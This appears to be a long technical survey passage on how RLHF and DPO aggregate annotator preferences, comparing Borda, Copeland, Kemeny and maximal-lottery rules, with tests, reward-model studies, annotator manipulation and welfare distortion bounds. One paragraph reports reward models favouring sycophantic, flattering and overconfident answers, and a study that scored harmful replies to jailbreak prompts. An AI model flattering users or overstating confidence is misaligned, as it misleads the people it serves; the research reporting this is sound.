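A tester can use the running example to test a pipeline whose details are unknown. The tester chooses three responses, or three kinds of response to a set of similar prompts, to serve as A, B and C. For each judgment, a program picks one of the five annotators' rankings at random and reports which of the two responses is higher in that ranking. The judgments then go through the developer's usual steps, including any majority vote. The tester repeats the whole run with different shares of C among the compared responses, keeping A and B equally common.

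The quantity to measure is each response's gain:

gain(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

If a policy trained on rewards is fully optimised, the difference between two rewards equals β times the difference between the corresponding gains. The final probabilities are a poorer guide to the rewards because they also depend on the reference policy. When the roles stand for kinds of response, the tester can estimate the gains by sampling from the trained and reference models and counting the responses of each kind.

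The table shows the predicted value of β · (gain(A) − gain(B)). A positive number means that training favours A over B.

| Share of C | RLHF or DPO, all judgments kept | IPO, all judgments kept | IPO, population majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.21 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 40% | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

A Borda-like pipeline switches from B to A when C's share passes one-fifth, while a Copeland-like one never switches. RLHF and DPO with majority labels also keep B ahead, by an amount that depends on the penalty or the stopping time. When the KL weight β is small, C's share has a large effect on DPO trained on all the judgments. At β = 0.1, training divides the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 8 when C's share is 10%, and multiplies it by about 115 when C's share is 40%.

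The switching point also shows where a pipeline falls between the two rules. If developers decide each comparison by a majority vote of a new panel, and the panel has probability g of picking the response that 60% of the population prefers, then A overtakes B when C's share exceeds 2g − 1.

| Label for each comparison | Share of C at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 20% |
| Majority of three | 30% |
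| Majority of five | 37% |
| Majority of 25 | 69% |
| Majority of the population | Never |

Anyone who stops the test at 40% would mistake a panel of seven, which switches at 42%, for full majority rule. The choice of loss function affects the switching point less. With all judgments kept, the exponential loss switches at about 17% and the probit loss at about 19%. A small test could not distinguish either from the logistic loss, which switches at 20%.

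Sampling error can also reverse the order of A and B. To reduce the chance of ranking them wrongly to 1%, a logistic fit needs about 640 comparisons when C's share is 10% and about 230 when it is 40%, not counting pairs that contain the same response twice. Near the threshold it needs many more.

### Separating the rules that choose B

Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all choose B in the running example, whatever C's share. A test can distinguish them by using the earlier cycle, where 60% prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 65% prefer c to a. The table gives the predicted policies when every pair is equally common and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

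| Training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO, all judgments kept | b 79%, a and c 11% each | b over 99.9% |
| RLHF or DPO, population majority labels | 33% each | 33% each |
| Self-play with a KL penalty | a 34%, b 40%, c 26% | a 42%, b 36%, c 22% |

Lowering β is the most informative step. Under Borda, this concentrates the policy on b, while under self-play it makes a the most likely response but leaves the other two with substantial probability. A loss that counts misordered pairs, as Kemeny's rule does, also ranks b first here. The running example distinguishes Kemeny from Borda when C's share is 40%, since Borda then chooses A and Kemeny chooses B.

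The tester should start from a reference policy that gives the three answers unequal probabilities. Training with a reward model fitted to majority labels leaves the policy at the reference, while self-play on those labels moves it toward one third each. If the reference policy already gives each answer one third, neither method changes it, and the results can look the same.

The proportions of the compared responses also affect the result. If a, b and c appear in the maximal lottery's ratio of 4 : 3 : 2, all three have a Borda score of one half, so training with an ordinary reward model leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy also produces the responses in that ratio, the final policy looks like a maximal lottery even though no self-play took place.

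Self-play can look like Borda when the KL weight is large. In the running example, its equilibrium satisfies

β · (gain(A) − gain(B)) = 0.5 · π(C) − 0.1

where π(C) is the final policy's own probability of producing C. If the penalty keeps that probability above one fifth, A gains more than B. A reference policy that rarely produces C avoids this problem. In a cycle, the tester should also average the policy over several rounds of self-play, because the latest policy may still be circling.

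### Results that imitate another rule

Stopping early can make a Borda-like pipeline appear to follow the majority. Suppose A makes up 10% of the compared responses, B 50% and C 40%. A has a Borda score of 0.65 and B of 0.55, so a complete fit ranks A first. But if training starts from equal rewards and each response has its own reward, each reward initially changes at a rate proportional to

D(y) · (Borda(y) − 1/2)

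This is 0.015 for A and 0.025 for B. B leads at first because it appears in more comparisons. Using A and B in equally many comparisons removes this effect, and testing several checkpoints shows whether their order has stopped changing.

A reward model may also favour longer text because of what it learned from other prompts. In the running example, with every pair equally common, A's fitted reward is 0.31 above B's. If B's text is longer and the model adds more than 0.31 for length, B comes first and the pipeline appears to apply Copeland's rule. The tester can correct for this by training with all six assignments of the three texts to the roles A, B and C and averaging the results by role. Each text then fills each role twice, so a fixed bonus for any one text cancels out.

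Missing comparisons can have the same effect. If annotators never compare A with C, the logistic fit scores B about 0.41 above both, and A's unanimous advantage over C doesn't affect the scores. The tester should therefore record how often each pair appears in the training data after any filtering.

*Aggregation* raises the related problem that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. If only the three annotators who rank B first compare A with B, while all five judge the other pairs, the data contain no wins for A over B. B's win total rises to 1.6 and A's falls to 1.0, so Borda chooses B. Assigning annotators to pairs at random prevents this.

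### What comparisons cannot reveal

If preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules and the maximal lottery all choose the same response, so a test on those preferences cannot distinguish them. A test can also fail to distinguish Borda from expected utility, the average of the annotators' utilities for a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a logistic fit ranks responses by expected utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that noise. A simulation with such noise could not show whether the fit follows Borda or expected utility.

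Ordinary training data often leave the preference matrix unknown. One annotator's choice of B over A shows only that someone prefers B. If 60% of people prefer B, a tester needs about 65 randomly chosen annotators for their majority to prefer B 95% of the time. Artificial annotators avoid this problem because the tester sets the matrix, but the result then applies to the pipeline, not to the people whose judgments a developer used.

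Even a complete matrix does not determine every voting rule's outcome. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that two populations can have the same preference matrix but different shares of people who rank each response first. No method that receives only the matrix can therefore reproduce random dictatorship for every population. The cycle above provides an example, with two electorates of twenty annotators:

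| Ranking | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 8 | 7 |
| c, a, b | 5 | 6 |

In both electorates, twelve annotators prefer a to b, fourteen prefer b to c and thirteen prefer c to a. But a is the first choice of seven annotators in the first electorate and six in the second, while c is the first choice of five in the first and six in the second. Random dictatorship would therefore choose a and c with different probabilities in the two electorates.

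The matrix does limit the possible first-choice shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so a response's first-choice share cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the running example, these limits are 40% for A, 60% for B and zero for C. They add up to 100%, so each share must equal its limit. In the cycle, the limits add up to 105%, so the shares can still vary somewhat.

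Matching a rule on the tested preferences also doesn't prove that the pipeline follows that rule on others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Hornischer and Terzopoulou on neural networks trained to imitate voting rules. The networks predicted the rules' winners accurately but often violated the rules' defining axioms on unfamiliar electorates. One likely reason is that many axioms constrain only rare patterns of preferences, which may never appear in training. Extracting a readable description of the rule from a trained network is still an open problem.

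A tester can still estimate how often a pipeline departs from a rule on the preferences it is likely to receive. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson take this approach to rules that elect several winners. They measure how often each rule violates an axiom on synthetic and real preferences.

### Experiments so far

The simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, described earlier, shows that fitted rewards follow Borda scores rather than expected utility, but it is much weaker evidence against Copeland. Candidates numbered below 0.8 tie with those above 0.8, because a coin flip decides which is better. If a tie counts as half a win, a candidate's Copeland score, as a share of its opponents, rises to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.4. The Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the same point. Within each group, both scores rise with the candidate's number, so the two rankings are nearly the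 same. The theorem still predicts Borda for these labels, but it would be hard to tell Borda from Copeland in a plot of the fitted rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' study of language-model reward models does not identify the rule either. They trained the models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of these prompts, one trained only on the harmlessness data for 3.7%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. They explain the 25.1% by Borda aggregation, but many other ways of combining the two objectives would also give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

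The same study describes a way to look for hidden context before running a test, called distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The tester then calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' average scores. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low r² suggests that something missing from the input affects the judgments, but it does not show that voting rules would disagree, because random noise that leaves every rule with the same winner can also lower r².

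An and colleagues compared several rules directly, but only with a separate adjustable score for each alternative. The most direct test on a language model is the three-colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, which amounts to two points of the test proposed here. RLHF selected A when C made up one third of the compared responses, and B when C was absent. The first result is incompatible with Copeland, Kemeny and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, since with 2,048 comparisons it would put B ahead of A in only about one dataset in a million.

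The experiment did not use shares of C between zero and one third, so it did not locate the switching point. The prompt also changed between the two conditions, because it listed the available colours. With no KL penalty, nearly all the probability went to the winner, so the order of the other two is hard to infer from the final policy. A moderate KL weight would let the tester compare all three gains.

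Gemma 2 2B is also a small model, and its answers are single-word colours. The result shows that the Borda prediction can hold in real gradient training of a language model, but it doesn't test whether the prediction holds when a model must generalise across long answers to many prompts.

### How often the rules agree

Identifying the rule matters more in practice if the rules often produce different winners. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) measured how often they do for search engines. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm looks for the best of several options by choosing which pairs to compare. Here the options were 136 rankers, each of which ordered documents using a single feature such as PageRank. The researchers compared two rankers by merging their results into one list and using simulated clicks to decide which did better. They made 400,000 such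 comparisons for each pair, then calculated the winners under different rules for many random subsets of the rankers.

| Rules compared | Share of matrices in which winners overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and von Neumann | 77.66% |

The von Neumann winner is the maximal lottery, and the table counts an overlap if the other rule's winner has any chance of being selected by that lottery. This makes agreement easier when the lottery includes many rankers. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner and the lottery are both that ranker, so they agree with Borda equally often. The gap of 26 percentage points between their rates of agreement with Borda must therefore come from matrices without a Condorcet winner, so at least 26% of the matrices had none.

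These figures depend heavily on how Zoghi and colleagues simulated the clicks. Their simulated users wanted to learn about several sides of a topic and kept reading after finding a relevant document. The full set of 136 rankers had no Condorcet winner under this model, but it had one under two other click models. The matrices were also all subsets of one large matrix, and the table does not separate small subsets from large ones. The 51% figure is therefore not a usable estimate for a handful of responses judged by people. In the random three-response datasets of Noothigattu and colleagues, by contrast, the Bradley–Terry fit ranked the Condorcet winner first about 92% of the time.

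*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) finds that Kemeny's rule and a Bradley–Terry fit put five language models in the same order, based on 15,000 rankings of their outputs. One is the base model, and the other four are versions of it trained on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The versions differ in how training selects or weights the raters, in some cases to form a representative panel. The best model's Bradley–Terry score is 0.38 and the base model's is −0.43, with the others well spread between them.

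This agreement concerns the ranking of whole models after training, not the rule that training applied to individual responses. Pooling many prompts can also hide disagreements between the rules on individual prompts, because a model that is slightly better on most prompts will tend to win under every rule.

Measuring how often Borda and Copeland choose the same response from human judgments requires at least three responses to each prompt, because the two rules always agree when there are only two. It also requires several annotators to compare each pair. Even when the population's preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, a small panel can produce different Borda and Copeland winners by chance. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by fitting that model to the data, simulating new labels from the fit with the same number of annotators, and counting how often the two winners differ.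 Only disagreement above that rate would suggest that the rules choose different winners for the population.

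## Which responses and whose preferences the Borda rule favours

A response's Borda score is also its average percentile rank. For each annotator, take the share of candidates that the annotator likes less than the response, then average over annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues write this as

Borda(y) = average over annotators i of F_i(u_i(y))

where u_i(y) is the utility of y to annotator i, and F_i(u) is the share of candidates with a utility below u, counting ties as half. The identity only changes the order of averaging, by taking opponents first and annotators second.

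In the running example, the top, middle and bottom responses on a ballot have percentile ranks of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. Two annotators put A at the top and three put it in the middle, so A scores an average of 0.63. Three put B at the top and two put it at the bottom, so B scores an average of 0.57.

Expected utility is the same average without F_i, so it depends on how much each annotator likes a response. Under Borda, a response's utility matters only through how many candidates it beats. If an annotator's utilities are roughly normally distributed, moving a response from average to one standard deviation above raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Moving it from two standard deviations above average to three raises its percentile only from 98 to 99.9. Borda therefore gives strong likes and dislikes less weight than expected utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can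 be bad, but can also be good, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Polarising and compromise responses

To prove that Borda can depart from expected utility even when every majority agrees with it, Siththaranjan and colleagues use three responses with these utilities:

| Response | Utility | Expected utility | Majority wins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
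| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 2 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Response a is polarising and b is a compromise. Copeland chooses a, which also has the highest expected utility, but Borda chooses b. If a were worth 4 to its supporters instead of 10, every comparison would have the same result, but a's expected utility would fall to 2.4 and b would be the better choice.

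The size of the majority that Borda can overrule depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a share s of annotators rank a polarising response first and a compromise second, and the rest rank the compromise first and the polarising response last. With n equally common candidates, the average win rates are

- s for the polarising response
- 1 − s/(n − 1) for the compromise

The compromise wins under Borda whenever s is below (n − 1)/n, but the polarising response wins under Copeland whenever s is above one half. In the running example, n = 3, s = 0.6, B is the polarising response and A is the compromise. With ten candidates, the compromise wins under Borda even if 89% of annotators rank the polarising response first.

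Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the consensus response, to which no group strongly objects. The Borda rule tends to choose such a response but doesn't always. If the two annotators who rank A, C, B in the running example ranked C, A, B instead, B would have 6 points, A 5 and C 4. B would then win, although two annotators rank it last and nobody ranks A last. A compromise needs to be near the top of most people's lists to win.

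### The college-advice case

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical company to show how ignoring the strength of people's preferences can cause harm. The company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the advice for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

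Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 unit by having to read past it. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users prefer the response without it. If these are the only two responses, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny's rule and the maximal lottery all choose the one without the information. The problem is in the comparisons, which record which response a user prefers but not how much it matters to them.

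Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can fully fix this. Their example has one response worth 0 to everyone and another that half the population likes and half dislikes. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to its supporters and −1 to its opponents, so its expected utility is 1. In another, it is worth 1 and −3, so its expected utility is −1. Half of each population prefers each response, so an algorithm that learns only from comparisons must give the same answer for both populations.

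With more candidates, Borda can do better than majority rule here. Suppose there are ten answers. High-income users rank an answer that omits the grant first and a similar answer that mentions it second. Low-income users rank the answer that mentions the grant first and the one that omits it last. The answer that mentions the grant then has an average win rate of 0.91, against 0.80 for the other, so Borda picks it even though 80% of users would vote to leave the grant out. Borda in effect uses the number of candidates ranked between the two answers as a measure of how strongly users prefer one to the other. This measure is unreliable because it depends on which responses the developers happened to sample.

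More detailed feedback could measure intensity directly. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to determine how preferences are distributed across the population, but one is not. The time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. A developer could also remove the hidden context by having the chatbot ask about a student's finances, so that it need not give every student the same answer.

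### Whose labels enter the average

The chatbot company's pool of annotators is also a problem, because Borda averages over the people who supply the labels and weights each person by how many they supply. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* shows that the choice of pool can affect the trained model. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a representative panel of PRISM's raters has a Bradley–Terry score of 0.27, compared with −0.13 for the version trained on the full pool.

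Some labels may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having any underlying view. If a share q of annotators choose at random, each response's Borda score becomes

(1 − q) · Borda(y) + q/2

where Borda(y) is its score among the others. The gaps between responses shrink but their order stays the same. Habits are more harmful than random answers, because an annotator who always picks the longer response adds a consistent vote for length.

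Random answers also make a split hard to interpret. If 60% of labels favour one response, 60% of people might prefer it and 40% the other. It could also be that 20% prefer it and 80% are indifferent and pick at random because the form has no option for a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish lasting differences between people from this effect of forced choice.

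### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Conflicting labelling instructions can have the same effect as a conflict between people. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues studied such a conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness, in the HH-RLHF dataset. They fine-tuned reward models from Meta's Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response, written by ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

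The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness labels. The helpfulness figure is high because a refusal is rarely the more helpful answer. On ordinary prompts, however, the model trained only on harmlessness labels picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on both.

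The researchers created part of this conflict by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite objective. They did this to hide which objective applied. With the original labels, a model trained on the combined data could predict the objective from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. It then scored responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to the others by helpfulness. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between annotators and researchers in the original study.

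The 25.1% figure therefore describes a dataset in which similar prompts have conflicting labels, not HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it. It also measures which responses a reward model scores higher. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the study does not show how often one would have produced the harmful responses.

### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning (DPL), described earlier as a way to look for hidden context, can also make a reward model more cautious. The range of scores that it predicts for a response represents how the response's utility varies with the hidden context, and it does not disappear as the amount of data grows. The mean-and-variance version predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s for each response. Its loss for one comparison is

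−log Φ((μ(preferred) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(preferred)² + s(rejected)²))

This is the probit loss, with the difference between the means divided by the combined spread of the two distributions. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

A developer can rank responses by the mean of this distribution or, more cautiously, by its 1st percentile, the score the response exceeds 99% of the time. A response that is helpful but harmful should have a high mean and a wide spread, so its 1st percentile should be low. The table compares both methods with the standard reward model, all trained on the combined labels.

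| Reward model | Ranks responses by | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best result, the model preferred the harmful response in 25 of the 187 pairs (13.4%), compared with 47 for the standard model. The improvement comes from the cautious ranking, since when they ranked by the mean, both DPL models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did.

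Ranking by the 1st percentile also changes whose preferences count, because it can effectively give a small minority a veto. If 2% of annotators strongly object to a response and the model learns this, the 1st percentile falls among their scores. This may be appropriate for responses that explain how to cause harm, but on political or artistic questions it would disadvantage polarising responses even more than Borda does.

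Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that comparisons alone cannot determine the means and variances in the mean-and-variance version. This is because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Neither change affects which response has the higher 1st percentile.

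The ambiguity is more serious when a prompt has only two responses, as in HH-RLHF. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b. The model can match this by putting a's mean about 0.25 above b's, with a standard deviation of 1 for a and 0.1 for b. Swapping the standard deviations fits equally well, so which fit a real network arrives at depends on what it has learned from other prompts. The cautious ranking puts b first under the original fit and a first under the swapped one.

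Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding two labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the low threshold and a 50% chance of exceeding the high one, its mean quality equals the high threshold and its standard deviation is the distance between the two thresholds. On four datasets with divided preferences, this method predicted preferences better than the alternatives Fang and colleagues tested, and it also improved the models trained on its rewards. But the extra labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the learned variances may not match the disagreement among people.

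A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it cannot represent a split between two groups of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a model that can produce several peaks and tests it on responses that several people rated. Distributions with more than one peak were more common where the raters disagreed strongly. This supports the idea that a reward model can learn how people disagree, and it is more direct evidence than the 2023 study offered. Developers must still decide how to turn a distribution into a ranking.

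### Misreporting preferences

Under Borda, annotators can help their favourite by ranking its main rival below responses they like less. In the running example, A wins with 7 points to B's 6. If two of the three annotators who rank B, A, C report B, C, A instead, A falls to 5 points, C rises to 4, and B wins. In pairwise data, these two annotators only have to answer falsely when comparing A with C.

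The ballots in the running example could be the result of misreporting. Suppose the two annotators who report A, C, B really rank the responses A, B, C. If they had been honest, B would have won with 8 points to A's 7. By moving B to last place, they make A the winner. The dataset would look the same if they really preferred C to B.

Copeland resists both manipulations because B beats A by three votes to two whatever anyone reports about C. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards misreporting when at least three candidates can win.

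Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this theorem to limit how well a training method can perform if it prevents manipulation. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, which is 20% for five annotators.

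To see where the loss comes from, suppose each of five annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. But it always picks somebody's favourite, which has an average utility of 0.2, and never picks the compromise. Borda would choose the compromise, which every annotator ranks second and four out of five prefer to any given favourite.

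Failing to prevent manipulation can also lead to bad policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest annotator can make one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, choose an almost worthless policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Ordinary Borda aggregation limits this influence because a percentile rank must lie between 0 and 1. One of k equally weighted annotators can change the gap between two Borda scores by at most 2/k, or 0.002 in a pool of 1,000. Large coordinated groups and close contests are therefore a greater concern than a single dishonest annotator.

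Extra assumptions make the tradeoff less severe. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the available policies can vary each feature's average independently. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and adjusts conservatively for estimation error. An annotator's possible gain from misreporting then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The method needs many annotators to approach the best average utility, and its guarantee requires n to grow faster than k².

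In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which rules are strategyproof when utilities are linear, ignoring estimation error. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, and so is a rule that holds a separate vote on each choice between two responses that the deployed model will face. Exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect on these votes because they use only its direction. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

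These results concern incentives, not how often annotators act on them. To manipulate a training run, annotators need to care about the resulting model and have some idea of how others will vote. Both conditions seem more likely to hold for organised users of a feedback button than for contractors who label unrelated prompts.

### Borda and bland responses

Halpern and colleagues repeat a classic criticism that Borda favours bland candidates with broad, moderate support over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. If this carries over to language models, the voting rule could be one reason their answers often seem cautious and alike.

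The theory supports only the claim that Borda can choose a compromise over a response that most people rank first. But a response in the exact middle of everyone's ranking scores one half, which is also the average score of all candidates, so it cannot win unless every candidate ties. A bland answer wins only if most annotators prefer it to most of the alternatives, and it then usually does well under majority rule too.

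A lack of variety across a model's answers is also different from blandness in any one answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, and the reference policy produces both equally often. The trained policy produces the majority's choice 60% of the time with a KL weight of 1, and 98% of the time with a KL weight of 0.1. Borda and Copeland pick the same winner when there are only two responses, so Borda's tendency to favour compromises cannot explain this loss of variety.

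*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. The penalty has two terms, one that rewards varied output and one that discourages departing from the reference policy, and a single weight controls both. Lowering that weight lets the model learn more from the annotators but also weakens the incentive for variety. The paper gives each term its own weight, which increased diversity while preserving quality. Removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, because the optimal policy would then produce only the response with the highest reward.

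The annotators' judgments are another possible cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses that an untuned model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This preference is part of the matrix P, so any rule that follows P would reflect it. The paper also cites measurements showing that the largest drop in diversity comes during DPO in some model families, but in others during fine-tuning on example answers, before any comparisons enter training.

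*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found other kinds of bias, involving length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), overconfidence, the writing style of particular models and the order of answers. Long, flattering and overconfident answers are not obviously bland. These biases could come from annotators' tastes or from patterns the network learned by accident, and the study does not attribute them to the Borda rule.

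None of these studies isolates the effect of the voting rule. A direct test would need a dataset with at least three responses per prompt and enough annotators to show which responses are polarising. Researchers could fit one reward model to the split labels and another to the majority labels, then train a policy against each, keeping the average KL divergence from the reference policy the same. If Borda makes models bland, the policy trained with the split labels should produce polarising responses less often than the other policy.

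## Welfare guarantees and the dispute over which rule to use

The ballots in the running example do not show whether A or B is better for the annotators on average. Suppose each annotator values their top response at 1, the middle at 0.5 and the bottom at 0. Then A's average utility is 0.7 and B's is 0.6. If the three annotators who rank B first instead value A at 0.1, A's average falls to 0.46 and B is the better choice, although the ballots are the same. As in the college-advice case, a rule that uses only comparisons can therefore pick the response with the lower average utility. Recent work puts limits on how large this loss can be.

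### Why noisy choices reveal something about utility

Annotators do not always pick the response they like more, and their mistakes carry information. Someone who slightly prefers B might pick it 60% of the time, and someone who strongly prefers it 99% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each annotator i their own utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that

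chance that annotator i picks y over z = σ(η · (u_i(y) − u_i(z)))

where η measures how sharply choices follow utility. (They write β for η, which here stands for the KL weight.) If η is 4.6, an annotator picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

If one person judged the same pair many times, developers could work out how much more that person values one response than the other. But training data usually pool answers from many people, and the pooled share does not determine the average difference in utility. With η at 4.6, both of these populations prefer B to A in 60% of comparisons:

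- everyone values B 0.09 above A
- 70% of people value B 0.38 above A, and 30% value A a full point above B

B has the higher average utility in the first population. In the second, A does, by about 0.03.

Halpern and colleagues explain that average utility can be recovered reliably only if the chance of picking a response is linear in the utility difference. The logistic curve instead flattens as the difference grows. An annotator who values A half a point above B picks A 91% of the time, and one who values A a full point above B picks A 99% of the time, so doubling the difference adds only eight percentage points to A's share.

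### Distortion

The distortion of a training method is its worst-case loss of average utility, expressed as a ratio:

distortion = largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion for elections in 2006, assuming that voters rank candidates by their true utilities. Under that assumption, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. In the running example, the two annotators who rank A first might value it at 1, while all other values are close to zero. Electing B would then lose nearly all the available utility.

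With noisy choices, the loss has a limit. The results of Gölz and colleagues concern a single prompt, unlimited data and a policy that can give each response any probability. The central quantity is

κ = η / (4σ(η) − 2)

which is close to η/2 when η is large. It compares the steepest slope of the choice curve, η/4, with the average slope between a utility difference of 0 and a difference of 1, which is σ(η) − 1/2.

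A short argument shows that a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most κ. Write U for average utility. Because the curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, any two responses satisfy

P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(z)

The same inequality holds on average when policies replace y and z. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons against any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With the lottery as y and the best policy as z, the left side is at least zero, so the right side is too, which means U(best)/U(lottery) is at most κ.

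No rule can guarantee a lower distortion if each annotator supplies only one comparison and the number of responses can be large. Suppose 19% of annotators value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and each of the rest at 0.1. If η is 4.6, annotators split evenly on every pair, so no rule can identify the special response from the data. Yet its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. The ratio of 2.3 is close to κ and approaches it as the 0.1 shrinks toward zero. If each annotator supplies several comparisons, the same limit applies to every rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others by majority.

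A Borda winner may lose to the best response in a direct comparison, so the argument for the lottery does not cover it. Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda's distortion is at most κ², which grows like η², and that it is at least about η when η is large. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of this gap by proving an upper bound of 2κ, or about η. (Halpern and colleagues give the older upper bound.)

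Alipour and Goyal also prove that Copeland's distortion is at most 2κ, and that it comes close to η when η is large. A Copeland winner either beats the best response by majority or beats some other response that does. A response that beats another by majority can have lower welfare, but by at most a factor of κ. Two such steps give a bound of κ² for Copeland, and a finer argument gives 2κ. The table uses whichever upper bound is smaller.

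| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lottery | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 | at most 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 | at most 4.69 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 | at most 10.00 |

At η = 4.6, a maximal lottery guarantees about 43% of the best average utility, while Borda and Copeland each guarantee about 21%. These bounds are no basis for choosing between Borda and Copeland, but the lottery has a better guarantee than both when choices are sharp, partly because it randomises. Alipour and Goyal prove that a deterministic rule that uses only rounded majority margins has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large. In a cycle with equal rounded margins, such a rule has to pick one response, which may have the lowest average utility.

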